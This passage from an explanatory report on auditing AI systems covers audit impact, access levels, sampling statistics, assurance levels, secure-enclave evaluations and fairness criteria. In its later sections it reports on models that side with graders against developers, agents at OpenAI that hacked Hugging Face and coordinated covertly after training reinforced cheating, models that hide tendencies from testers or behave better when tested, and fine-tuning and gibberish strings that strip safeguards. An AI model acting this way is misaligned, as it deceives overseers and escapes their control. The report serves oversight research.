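| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 6.6% |

The named companies improved most for the group that the audit had shown they were failing, and IBM and Microsoft both referred to the study when they announced their updates, so the audit very likely contributed. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody had tested their products in 2017 and they may have been improving too. The figures show only that in 2018 both were about as inaccurate as the named companies had been a year earlier.

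No one can separate the effect of the publicity from that of the private warning. A company that hadn't known about the problem might have fixed it after receiving the paper, even without press coverage. Naming several rivals at once probably helped, because each could expect the others to fix their products and advertise the fixes.

IBM's response shows why someone outside the company needed to repeat the test. The company announced an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only the predictions its software made with at least 99% confidence, while the researchers counted all of them.

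The improvement was also narrow, because it was in guessing people's gender, while police use the technology to identify them. In 2019 NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms on whether two photographs showed the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. According to *Outsider Oversight*, NIST had tested such software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups, and began measuring them only after Gender Shades. This change may have been the audit's most useful result, since NIST tests most of the industry and two researchers could test only a few products.

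Some of the fixes also caused harm. To make its training data more varied, IBM built a dataset of faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users had never agreed to this. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) describes five ethical concerns about facial recognition audits and warns that auditors can add to the harms they study.

In June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to the police until Congress had passed a law governing it. Microsoft later announced that it would retire its gender classifier. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* presents these decisions as part of the project's impact. The League is Joy Buolamwini's own organisation and not a neutral source,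 but its account also credits Floyd's murder and growing opposition to surveillance. The audits did not create the political pressure on the companies, but they gave critics figures to quote.

Publicity has limits as a sanction. It quickly got the companies to fix a fault that they could repair with better data while losing few sales. Persuading them to give up police customers took two more years and a national protest movement. A company can also promise to change and then wait for public attention to fade. *Outsider Oversight* notes that researchers had to audit Facebook's job and housing advertisements repeatedly and found that discrimination continued after the company had said it would stop.

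### Fines, reforms and withdrawals

Gender Shades may be famous because its effects were unusual. To find out how often audits have such effects, Birhane and colleagues looked at what followed the 341 academic audit studies they had collected, and at work by auditors in six other domains: journalism, civil society, government, law firms, consultancies and companies that publish audits of themselves. They counted almost any consequence, including press coverage.

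It is unclear whether most of the academic studies led to any change, and few seem to have aimed for it. Only 14% of the abstracts of product audits mentioned accountability, compared with a third of those for ecosystem audits. Some audits did lead to a withdrawal. For example, the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images, a widely used collection of training images, took it down after an audit.

Journalists had the most impressive record of bringing about change. Reporting by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to a settlement in which the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using a tool for choosing who saw housing advertisements. It also helped end the use of an algorithm that had favoured rich patients in cities when allocating donated livers. Civil society groups often won in court. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, for example, won a student's lawsuit against the exam surveillance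 company Proctorio.

Fines came from regulators such as the ICO, which fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. The ICO's ordinary audits are much milder and end in recommendations and one of four assurance ratings, from high to very limited. Audits by consultancies had the least visible effect. Birhane and colleagues examined three consultancies and found no clear direct effect on the audited systems from the work of two, Eticas and BABL AI. The third was ORCAA, HireVue's auditor.

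The survey shows that journalists' audits have led to documented change, but not how often they do or whether confidential audits do worse. Outside academia, it looked at a handful of prominent organisations, such as two news outlets and three consultancies, and it relied on published reports and news stories for evidence of impact. A newspaper has good reason to announce that its investigation changed something. But if a consultant privately persuades a client to drop a harmful product, or an internal audit works as intended, nobody outside may ever hear of it.

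Birhane and colleagues doubt that the type of auditor matters most. They put more weight on whether the auditor names a target, defines the harm precisely and makes a specific demand. But in the clearest successes, someone with legal power also acted on the findings. For example, journalists showed that Facebook's advertising tools discriminated, but holding the company to a settlement required the Justice Department and the courts.

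Public bodies are a useful comparison because they seldom have customers to lose. Rotterdam used a model to identify welfare recipients who might be committing fraud. Journalists who audited the model had far more access than outsiders usually get, including control over its parameters and knowledge of what it was trained to predict. They found that it was biased against immigrants and often labelled them as fraudsters. Hartmann and colleagues credit the audit with exposing the harm, but don't trace any change in the city's policy to it.

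In other public-sector cases, legal challenges led to the change. The American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against an algorithm's cuts to benefits for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho. In Britain, Foxglove's challenges contributed to the reversal of algorithmic A-level grades, and the Home Office stopped using an algorithm that sorted visa applications. People can ask a court to undo an algorithm's decision to cut their benefits or grades, but they have no such decision to contest when a commercial face recognition product might misidentify them one day.

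### Should outsiders have a formal role?

In the Facebook housing case, journalists and researchers exposed the discrimination, the Justice Department negotiated a settlement, and the consulting firm Guidehouse then served as an independent reviewer under it. Both *Outsider Oversight* and Hartmann and colleagues call on lawmakers to plan for such a division of labour instead of leaving it to chance.

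*Outsider Oversight* bases its proposal on 13 audit schemes in other fields, from organic food to nursing homes. It compares how each scheme chooses its targets and sets the scope, how independent the auditors are, what access they have, what professional standards they follow, and what happens after they report. In all 13, auditors had some way to see confidential information, which most outside auditors of AI lack. The paper recommends a national system for reporting harms from algorithms, a board to oversee auditors, and a register of results. It also recommends opening accreditation to journalists and campaign groups as well as academics.

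The reporting system would help regulators decide where to send auditors. One study of nursing homes found that complaints predicted how well a home would do at its next inspection. But complaints can also mislead, because people in poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain about things like the state of their streets. A regulator that relied only on complaints could overlook the people whom algorithms harm most.

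Hartmann and colleagues define an audit ecosystem as an "open dynamic partial self-organizing community" of varied auditors who are independent of one another but rely on one another's work. "Open" means that audits connect with other forms of accountability, such as enforcement and incident reports. "Dynamic" means that methods can change as AI does and affected people can take part. The auditors are partly self-organising because they share findings and choose some of their targets themselves.

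They give three reasons why internal audits aren't enough. Companies can use them for "audit washing", covering up a harmful product with a favourable report. Staff may also learn to satisfy a fixed measure without reducing the harm it is meant to track, and fixed standards go out of date when the technology changes. One of their examples is Wirecard, a German payments company where several audits missed fraud that investigative journalists later uncovered. Wirecard's auditors were outside firms under contract, though, so the case shows that hiring an outsider doesn't solve the problem either.

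One argument for including researchers and civil society in audits, made by Hartmann and colleagues, is that people who work with immigrants or welfare claimants will recognise harms that engineers wouldn't think to measure. Affected people may also speak more freely to these outside groups than to the company. As long as only companies can study their own systems, regulators and the public have to rely on the companies' accounts of what those systems do.

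Outside auditors are criticized for choosing narrow targets, often the ones most likely to make news. Gender Shades covered one task, which the companies then fixed. Companies can also exploit narrow results. The face recognition company Clearview AI advertised itself as "100% accurate" across demographic groups under a method devised by the American Civil Liberties Union, but that result did not address complaints about how it had obtained its photographs. Insiders have the same weakness, and critics have accused Twitter, Facebook and HireVue of concentrating on measurable kinds of unfairness while neglecting privacy and whether their products work at all. ORCAA's audit of HireVue, however, was criticized as too general to support any particular demand. Precise questions seem better than vague ones, as long as many different people get to ask them.

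A more serious difficulty for enforcement is that outsiders follow no common standard, so a campaign group could try twenty measures of bias and publish only the worst result. Hartmann and colleagues reply that other researchers would soon check the result and that campaigners wouldn't risk their reputations. The second argument puts rather too much trust in campaigners. The first is stronger because anyone can try to repeat a published test, which isn't possible with a confidential one.

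A written standard wouldn't by itself make auditors agree. *Outsider Oversight* cites a study in which food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. For AI, it would make sense to let outsiders find problems by any method, and to have a regulator or trained auditor confirm each problem by an agreed method before anyone is punished.

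Outside auditors also have limited time and money. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, argues that relying on them shifts responsibility from companies to researchers and affected communities. Hartmann and colleagues agree that this is a danger. They call for public funding and say outside audits should supplement the work of companies and regulators, not replace it.

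Finally, critics say that outsiders have too little access to the systems they audit, though the record is mixed. Bloomberg reporters needed only prompt access to show bias in the image generator Stable Diffusion, which they did by generating 5,100 pictures of people. Researchers who studied an algorithm used by Austria's public employment service had only documents and could not check whether these described the real system accurately. Hartmann and colleagues want at least black-box access for any researcher, and deeper access for those an authority has vetted.

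## What can an auditor verify at each level of access?

The lender could give its auditor a folder of policies, a login for the scoring tool, last year's applications or a full copy of the model. Koshiyama and colleagues ranked seven levels of access to an AI system. Hartmann and colleagues condensed these to six and matched most of them with real audits. Applied to the lender, the levels look like this:

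| Access | What the auditor could show | What the auditor could not show | Real audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | The lender has a written procedure for testing the tool for bias | That the documents describe the tool the lender really uses | Austria's employment service |
| Black-box queries | Changing only the postcode lowers an invented applicant's score | How often this happens to real applicants | Bloomberg on Stable Diffusion |
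| Real inputs | The tool approves 60% of the lender's white applicants and 42% of its Black applicants | Whether its predictions were right | Pymetrics, with the company's help |
| Outcomes | Black borrowers who repaid had lower scores than white borrowers who repaid | Whether a different design would have closed the gap | ProPublica on reoffending scores |
| Control over settings and training goal | Retraining the tool without postcodes narrows the gap | Which internal calculations produce a given score | Rotterdam's welfare fraud model |
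| White-box | Which internal features drive the scores | Whether loan officers follow the scores | None by outsiders |

Each level includes the ones above it, except that auditors who can query a system often don't get its documents.

Documents are the weakest evidence about how a system behaves, as the researchers in Austria found, but they are better evidence about procedures. If the law requires a bias test every quarter and the lender can't produce a record of last quarter's test, the auditor has found a violation without testing the tool.

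Auditors often can't get data on outcomes, even when the company cooperates. A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so an auditor can check its approvals against actual repayment, but not its rejections.

An auditor who can change a model's settings, as the journalists in Rotterdam could, can run experiments. Hartmann and colleagues explain that such interventions can establish what causes a result. Reading the source code is less useful than one might expect, because an AI system's behaviour depends heavily on the data it learned from.

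Hartmann and colleagues list no outside audit with white-box access, which they think only internal auditors and possibly contracted ones can get. Some outsiders have since come close to that level of access. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, fine-tuned (trained further) several intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with whatever was grading it, against the developer's wishes, 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. This was research, not an audit, but an auditor with access to only one version would have seen only one of those rates.

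Apollo wants outside assessors to examine training runs as well as finished models, because it worries that a model could develop bad tendencies during training and learn to hide them before outsiders test it. Apollo proposes three tiers of access: intermediate versions of the model, then the training data and transcripts, then records of how the developer responded to warning signs.

### Is black-box access enough?

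Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that rigorous audits require more than black-box access. As far as the public knew at the time, outside audits of the leading proprietary models had relied on black-box queries and a few summary documents.

The main concern with black-box audits is that they can miss failures nobody thinks to look for. A language model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones might cause trouble. Ordinary test questions can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. An auditor with white-box access can calculate which small changes to an input push the model closer to failing, and use them to search for failures. This works best on images. Text is harder because a word can't change by a tiny amount, but such searches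 still find strings of apparent gibberish that break a model's safeguards and that a human tester would almost certainly never type.

White-box access also lets auditors fine-tune the model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but several studies found that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely removed these refusals. An auditor who can do the same learns what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, which is important if customers can fine-tune the model or thieves might steal it. An auditor with only black-box access who receives a refusal may not even know whether it came from the model or a separate filter.

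Casper and colleagues also hope that white-box methods can provide evidence that a fault is absent. Their example is a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. A black-box auditor can only look for pandering in conversations, while a white-box auditor could check whether the model's internal activity differs when a user claims to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier could tell the two apart, the model would be very unlikely to treat them differently. This seems optimistic for a large language model, which probably registers what users say about their politics, so a classifier could tell them apart whether or not the model panders. Casper and colleagues concede that such tools are imperfect and that nobody has yet scaled up a thorough analysis of a model's workings.

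They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, training data, documentation, deployment details and internal test results. Auditors of widely used training datasets have found hateful material and images of child abuse that others had overlooked. This material would be hard to discover by querying a finished model.

The paper is mostly a survey of techniques. It makes a good case that deeper access reveals more kinds of problems, but doesn't measure how many more problems a real audit would catch. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who developed them with white-box access to an open model and then tried them on the closed ones. Casper and colleagues count this as a success for white-box methods, but it also means that a black-box auditor can get some of the benefit of those methods by working on an open model first.

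Some audits have exposed problems in AI systems with only black-box access. Hartmann and colleagues cite Gender Shades, Bloomberg's study of Stable Diffusion and an audit of YouTube's recommendations as examples, though they agree with Casper and colleagues that such access is insufficient. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that queries provide concrete evidence about the system being audited, work regardless of its design, and carry less risk than deeper access.

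These positions are compatible, because finding a fault is much easier than ruling one out. Anyone with an account can repeat a query that produced a discriminatory answer, but Casper and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, no finite number of good answers can guarantee that a system never discriminates. Black-box access may therefore be enough for a regulator to prove a violation, but it usually isn't enough to certify that a system is safe.

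Readers of an audit report therefore need to know what access the auditor had, and Casper and colleagues ask auditors to disclose it. The rating scheme in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* goes further by making "inadequate access" the lowest of its four ratings, below the rating for systems that fail to meet baseline industry expectations. The whole system gets the lowest rating if there is even one stage of its life cycle that auditors can't properly examine. This rule is sensible because a company could otherwise improve its rating by withholding its worst evidence.

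### What can a sample prove?

Statistics can put a number on what a clean set of tests leaves open. Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot n independent requests and it handles every one properly. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that the auditor can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time:

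(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A system that passes all 300 of its tests could still have a failure rate of almost 1%. At that rate, a chatbot that answers a million requests a day would mishandle nearly 10,000 of them. A single failure among the 300 tests would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests with no failures.

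Comparing two groups also takes more data than people tend to expect. Suppose a hiring tool selects 50% of one group and 40% of another, which puts it exactly on the four-fifths line. The number of people the auditor needs from each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With only 100 people per group, that chance drops to about 30%, so an audit of a small employer will usually miss a real gap of this size. To detect a gap half as wide, 50% against 45%, the auditor would need about 1,560 people per group.

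Even with 385 people per group, an auditor might not be able to tell whether the tool breaks a four-fifths rule. If the auditor observed selection rates of 50% and 40%, the 95% confidence interval for the impact ratio would run from about 0.68 to 0.94. The auditor could conclude that the tool selects the groups at different rates, but not whether the true ratio is above or below 0.80.

All these figures assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the 300 requests are 30 rewordings each of ten questions, the auditor may have learned little more than ten tests would show, and ten clean tests only rule out failure rates above about 26%. If all 300 requests are in English, but a fifth of users write in another language in which the chatbot fails 10% of the time, the overall failure rate is at least 2%. That is twice the supposed limit, and more tests in English would not reveal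 it.

Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. An auditor could give the lender's tool 385 invented applicants from each group, with matching incomes and job histories, and find no difference between the groups. But if the tool marks down part-time workers, and part-time work is more common in one group, real applicants from the groups would still fare differently. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it also breaks the assumption. So does an attacker who keeps trying requests until one works, rather than picking them at random. If the attacker can automate the search, even a failure that occurs once in 10,000 requests may be easy to find.

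### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for auditing frontier AI developers, those at or near the state of the art. It combines access, time and how far the auditor trusts the company. The costs are rough guesses that they describe as very uncertain, and the last column gives their forecasts from January.

| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Cost | Readiness |
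|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box queries to several versions, with filters on or off; a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policies | Abilities that take skill to elicit; gaps between documents and practice; concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; safety documents; incident records; interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; ignored policies in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
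| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; the right to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; short-notice inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

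At AAL-2 the auditor relies less on the company's word than at AAL-1, repeats some of the company's tests, and checks that the model being audited is the one customers use. Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* discussed ways to prove which version of a model is running, and the workshop's report describes such proof as feasible with current methods.

AAL-2 also requires auditors to look beyond individual products, because a correct finding about one can mislead people about the rest of the company. A developer may run internal models with wider permissions than its public chatbot, or versions with different safeguards for particular customers. It may protect its public service well but store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) on a poorly secured server. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

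AAL-3 depends on compute accounting, which means tracking a company's computing power closely enough to notice a large undisclosed training run. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, and Brundage and colleagues think it may eventually be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would assume that the other might cheat. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

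*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calls the scope of AAL-2 and above the most expansive in the literature. It contrasts this with AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. AEF-1 covers access to systems, data and documents but doesn't require access to the code, the development process or the people who built the system, so an evaluator could meet it and still fall well short of AAL-2.

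The columns on what each level can and can't detect are also predictions. Nobody has planted known faults in an AI company and counted how many an AAL-2 audit finds that an AAL-1 audit misses. The higher levels are surely more likely to catch negligence, but we can only guess how much more likely.

### Has any audit reached the second level?

As of early December 2026, no auditor appears to have published an audit that claims AAL-2, although Brundage and colleagues had hoped AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. The closest is probably a pilot that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents inside these companies could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission.

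Like an AAL-2 audit, the pilot looked at whole companies instead of single products. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem. The companies also provided non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. They had no right to approve the final report.

The assessment fell short in other respects. It covered only the month from 16 February to 16 March, and METR relied partly on what the companies told it. A company could leave at any point before approving the release of its information, and METR would not have mentioned it, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Companies could also redact non-public information, and METR flagged this only if it considered the omission highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR sometimes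 left out unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It acknowledges that the need for good relations with companies affected its decisions, and that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026, without assigning it an assurance level.

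### Deep access without leaks

Some laws entitle auditors to access. Otherwise the company decides, and it has reason to be cautious, because an auditor with a copy of the weights is one more person who could leak them. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

One solution is to keep the weights on the company's servers and let the auditor run tests remotely. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access if the auditor can run any analysis but can't copy the model. The auditor could write the tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. But some results that seem harmless would let a clever auditor reconstruct the weights. Companies will therefore want to refuse certain requests, and someone has to judge whether a refusal is meant to protect security or to hide a problem.

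Auditors can also work on the company's premises, as inspectors do at nuclear sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 of them, from about 80 countries. In mergers, a "clean team" reads the other company's secrets but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Non-disclosure agreements and professional sanctions also help protect secrets. Casper and colleagues think auditors under such rules may pose less risk than the company's own researchers, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

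METR tried on-site work in the summer of 2026, after AI agents at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to MINT Research, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct a message board on which the agents had communicated. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training. This was arguably the most important question, because OpenAI's own account reported that a training run had reinforced complex cheating. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, puts the cost of the investigation's tokens (the units by which developers charge for model use) at $400,000, which OpenAI covered with credits. Even without salaries, that is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimated for an entire AAL-1 audit.

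Secure enclaves use hardware to protect both the developer's and the evaluator's secrets. An enclave is a protected environment on a computer chip that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also issues a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer and an evaluator can use an enclave together. Both check the fingerprint, then the developer uploads its encrypted model and the evaluator uploads its encrypted test questions. Nothing runs until each has reviewed and approved the other's code. The enclave releases the results to the recipients both sides have agreed on. If part of the code is secret, software checks that the hidden part uses only permitted functions, none of which can send data out.

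A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute showed that the method could work, but it involved nothing confidential. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that the model, GPT-2, and the test data were both public. OpenMined, a non-profit, developed the software for this trial and its 2026 successor.

The 2026 pilot used a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and unpublished questions from the AILuminate safety benchmark. AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage leads, graded the answers, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. AVERI sent Google a confidential report and nobody published a score, so the public learned that the method worked but not how safe the model was.

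In Google's announcement of the pilot, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report, which all three co-wrote, qualifies this claim. Some of Google's code was too difficult to rewrite with open components, so AVERI agreed to run it without a full inspection. The enclave was on Google's cloud, and Google's own services signed and verified the fingerprint. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system from its source code to confirm that it matched. There is no sign that anything leaked, but AVERI had to rely partly on trust in Google to keep its test prompts hidden from the company.

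Trask and colleagues, citing tests by the chipmaker Nvidia, put the computing overhead at less than 5%. Legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck. The model fitted on a single chip, but the largest models would need many enclaves working together.

The pilot was still a black-box test, because AVERI sent questions and graded answers without looking inside the model. An enclave holds the weights and can run the evaluator's code, so an auditor could in principle also use one to examine the model's internals, if the developer approved the code.

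## When does technical evidence mislead an auditor?

An auditor with deep access and a large sample can still give readers the wrong idea of a system. This can happen before testing starts, because the choice of criterion may decide whether the system passes.

### One tool, two verdicts

Suppose the invented lender's tool flags applicants who are likely to default, and the lender turns down everyone the tool flags. Two groups apply, each with 1,000 people. If all of them got loans, 30% of group A and 50% of group B would default.

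| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 300 | 500 |
| Would repay | 700 | 500 |
| Flagged, would default | 210 | 350 |
| Flagged, would repay | 90 | 150 |
| Share of flagged applicants who would default | 70% | 70% |
| Share of defaulters whom the tool misses | 30% | 30% |
| Share of repayers whom the tool flags | 13% | 30% |
| Share of applicants approved | 70% | 50% |

An auditor who checks whether a flag predicts default equally well in both groups will pass the tool, because 70% of the flagged applicants in each would default. But the tool flags 30% of the applicants who would repay in group B and only 13% in group A, so an auditor who compares those rates will fail it. It also fails the four-fifths limit, since the approval rates are 50% in group B and 70% in group A, a ratio of 0.71.

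Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this conflict is a matter of arithmetic:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group's applicants who would default. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged applicants who would default. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of defaulters whom the tool misses, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of repayers whom it flags. With a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3, the terms after p/(1 − p) multiply to 0.3 in both groups. Since p/(1 − p) is 1 for group B and 0.43 for group A, the FPR must be 30% for group B and 13% for group A. PPV, FNR and FPR can all be equal across groups only if the base rates are equal or the tool never makes a mistake.

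Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The developer, Northpointe, answered that the label meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both sides could be right because, in the data that ProPublica used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years.

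Some writers think unequal false positive rates are a poor sign of unfairness. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) gives the example of predicting whether people are tall. Because men are taller on average, a tool whose scores mean the same thing for both sexes will still wrongly label a larger share of short men than short women as tall. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) notes that the rate also depends on who else is in the pool. If a lender turns down 150 of the 500 applicants in group B who would repay, the group's false positive rate is 30%. If the lender then attracted and approved 500 more applicants from the group who were certain to repay, the rate would drop to 15%, even though the same 150 good applicants would still be turned down.

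But the 30% matters to someone in group B who would repay, because that person is more than twice as likely to be refused as a similar person in group A. If the lender charged flagged applicants 20% interest instead of refusing them, and charged everyone else 10%, people in group B who repaid would pay an average of 1.7 percentage points more in interest than those in group A.

A lender can equalise false positive rates by using a different cut-off for each group, but this leaves some applicants worse off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an artificial example with the same base rates. With one cut-off for everybody, the false positive rates were 26.7% in the riskier group and 9.3% in the safer group. Lowering the cut-off for the safer group raised its rate to 26.9%, which made the rates almost equal but wrongly flagged nearly three times as many good applicants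 in that group and helped nobody in the other. The share of the safer group's flags that were correct also fell, from 68.5% to about 54%.

To make enforcement work, the law should name the test and the largest acceptable gap before anyone audits. Otherwise the lender can wait for the results and then pick a test it passes. Naming a test in law doesn't settle whether it is the best one, which Chouldechova regards as a social and ethical question. The base rates may also be wrong, because an auditor can only estimate how many rejected applicants would have repaid.

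### Is the audited version the one people use?

Even with the right criterion, the auditor may have tested a version of the tool that customers never encounter. One safeguard is a model signature. A standard mathematical function turns the model's files into a short string of characters, called a fingerprint, that changes if even one number in the model does. The auditor puts the fingerprint in the report and signs it with a cryptographic key, so nobody can alter it unnoticed. A regulator can later compute the fingerprint of the lender's live model and check that it matches the one in the report, which would show that the files are the same.

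A fingerprint covers only the files used to compute it. The cut-off score may be in a separate settings file, and a chatbot also depends on its written instructions, filters and any search tool it uses. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) compared product recommendations from AI systems' consumer interfaces with those from the same companies' APIs, the channels that programmers use. The two differed in whether they displayed sources and in which websites those sources came from. An auditor who tested only the API would have described something that shoppers don't see, and a fingerprint of the model alone wouldn't reveal the difference. The signature therefore has to cover the whole configuration.

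A mismatch also doesn't show whether a change matters. Correcting a trivial error and retraining the model from scratch both produce a new fingerprint.

Auditors who can't get the files can look for changes from outside by asking the same questions at regular intervals. If a scoring tool always gives the same application the same result, a single different result proves that something has changed. If an update alters 1% of all decisions, 300 typical test applications have a 95% chance of catching it. If it alters one decision in 10,000, the chance is only 3%. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so the auditor has to ask each question repeatedly and compare how often each kind of answer comes up.

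Audit findings go out of date sooner when the system changes more often. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion about a frontier AI company may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. If the lender retrains its tool every month, an annual audit describes the version it used for one month of the year. A finding can also go out of date without any change to the tool, for instance if the lender starts advertising to students and its applicants change.

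Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when any of those conditions fails. They would combine occasional thorough audits with extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and with automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. This seems right, but someone still has to notice that a condition has failed, and the company, which usually knows first, has a strong incentive to call an update minor.

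### When the auditee recognises the auditor

Volkswagen's diesel cars ran more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road. An AI company that can tell which requests come from an auditor could likewise give the auditor better answers than it gives its users. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) note that regulators must currently notify platforms before an audit. They cite two episodes at Meta. In one, researchers found inconsistencies in data the company had given them. In the other, critics pointed out that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during a study of it. Neither discrepancy proves that Meta meant to deceive anyone.

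Theoretical work on defending against this began with a simpler problem. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) considers a company that answers the auditor honestly and then switches to another model. The new model must give the same answers to the auditor's questions, because the auditor could ask them again, but it can treat everyone else differently.

Suppose a group has 200 possible applicants. An auditor tests a lender's tool on 100 of them, chosen at random, and the tool approves 60. The lender then replaces the tool with a model that repeats those 100 decisions but can decide the other 100 in any way. The group's approval rate could now be anywhere from 30% to 80%, although the auditor's estimate of 60% was reasonable at the time.

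Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if the company can't move the result far from the auditor's estimate by switching to another permitted model. For every model that the company might use and that agrees with all the answers so far, the difference between the two groups' approval rates must be within a chosen margin of that estimate.

An auditor can do this with few questions if the company's models are simple and the auditor knows what kind they are. Suppose the auditor knows that the lender approves everyone whose income is above a cut-off somewhere between zero and $100,000. The auditor asks about an applicant with $50,000, then about one with $25,000 or $75,000 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range. After ten questions, the auditor knows the cut-off to within about $100, and the lender can't move it further than that without contradicting an answer. Yan and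 Zhang found the best strategy for any known family of models. That strategy takes far too long to compute in general, so they also designed one that is faster to compute and needs only somewhat more questions.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that if a company's models are flexible enough to fit any set of decisions, no strategy for choosing audit questions beats picking them at random. An auditor then can't infer anything from the model's answer about one applicant about how it might treat the next. Many modern models are close to being this flexible. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators should get more than black-box access.

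Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, worked out how much room this leaves the company. The gap between the groups' approval rates can grow after the audit by at least:

(N − B) ÷ s

Here B is the number of people the auditor asks about, s is the size of the larger group, and N is the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap. Suppose the tool approves 60% of each of two groups of 1,000. To favour one group as much as possible, the company would approve the 400 people it had rejected in that group and reject the 600 it had approved in the other, so N is 1,000. If the auditor asks about 300 people, the company could still create a gap of 70 percentage points, even if it had wanted to reverse the decisions for all 300. To limit the gap to 10 points, the auditor would have to ask about 900 people.

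This worst case assumes a company that can build any model it likes and doesn't care about losing good customers. When Verma and colleagues tried the manipulation with ordinary models, the gaps were smaller than the formula gives. They also shrank when the auditor concentrated on borderline cases instead of choosing people at random. Larger audits reduced the problem but never removed it.

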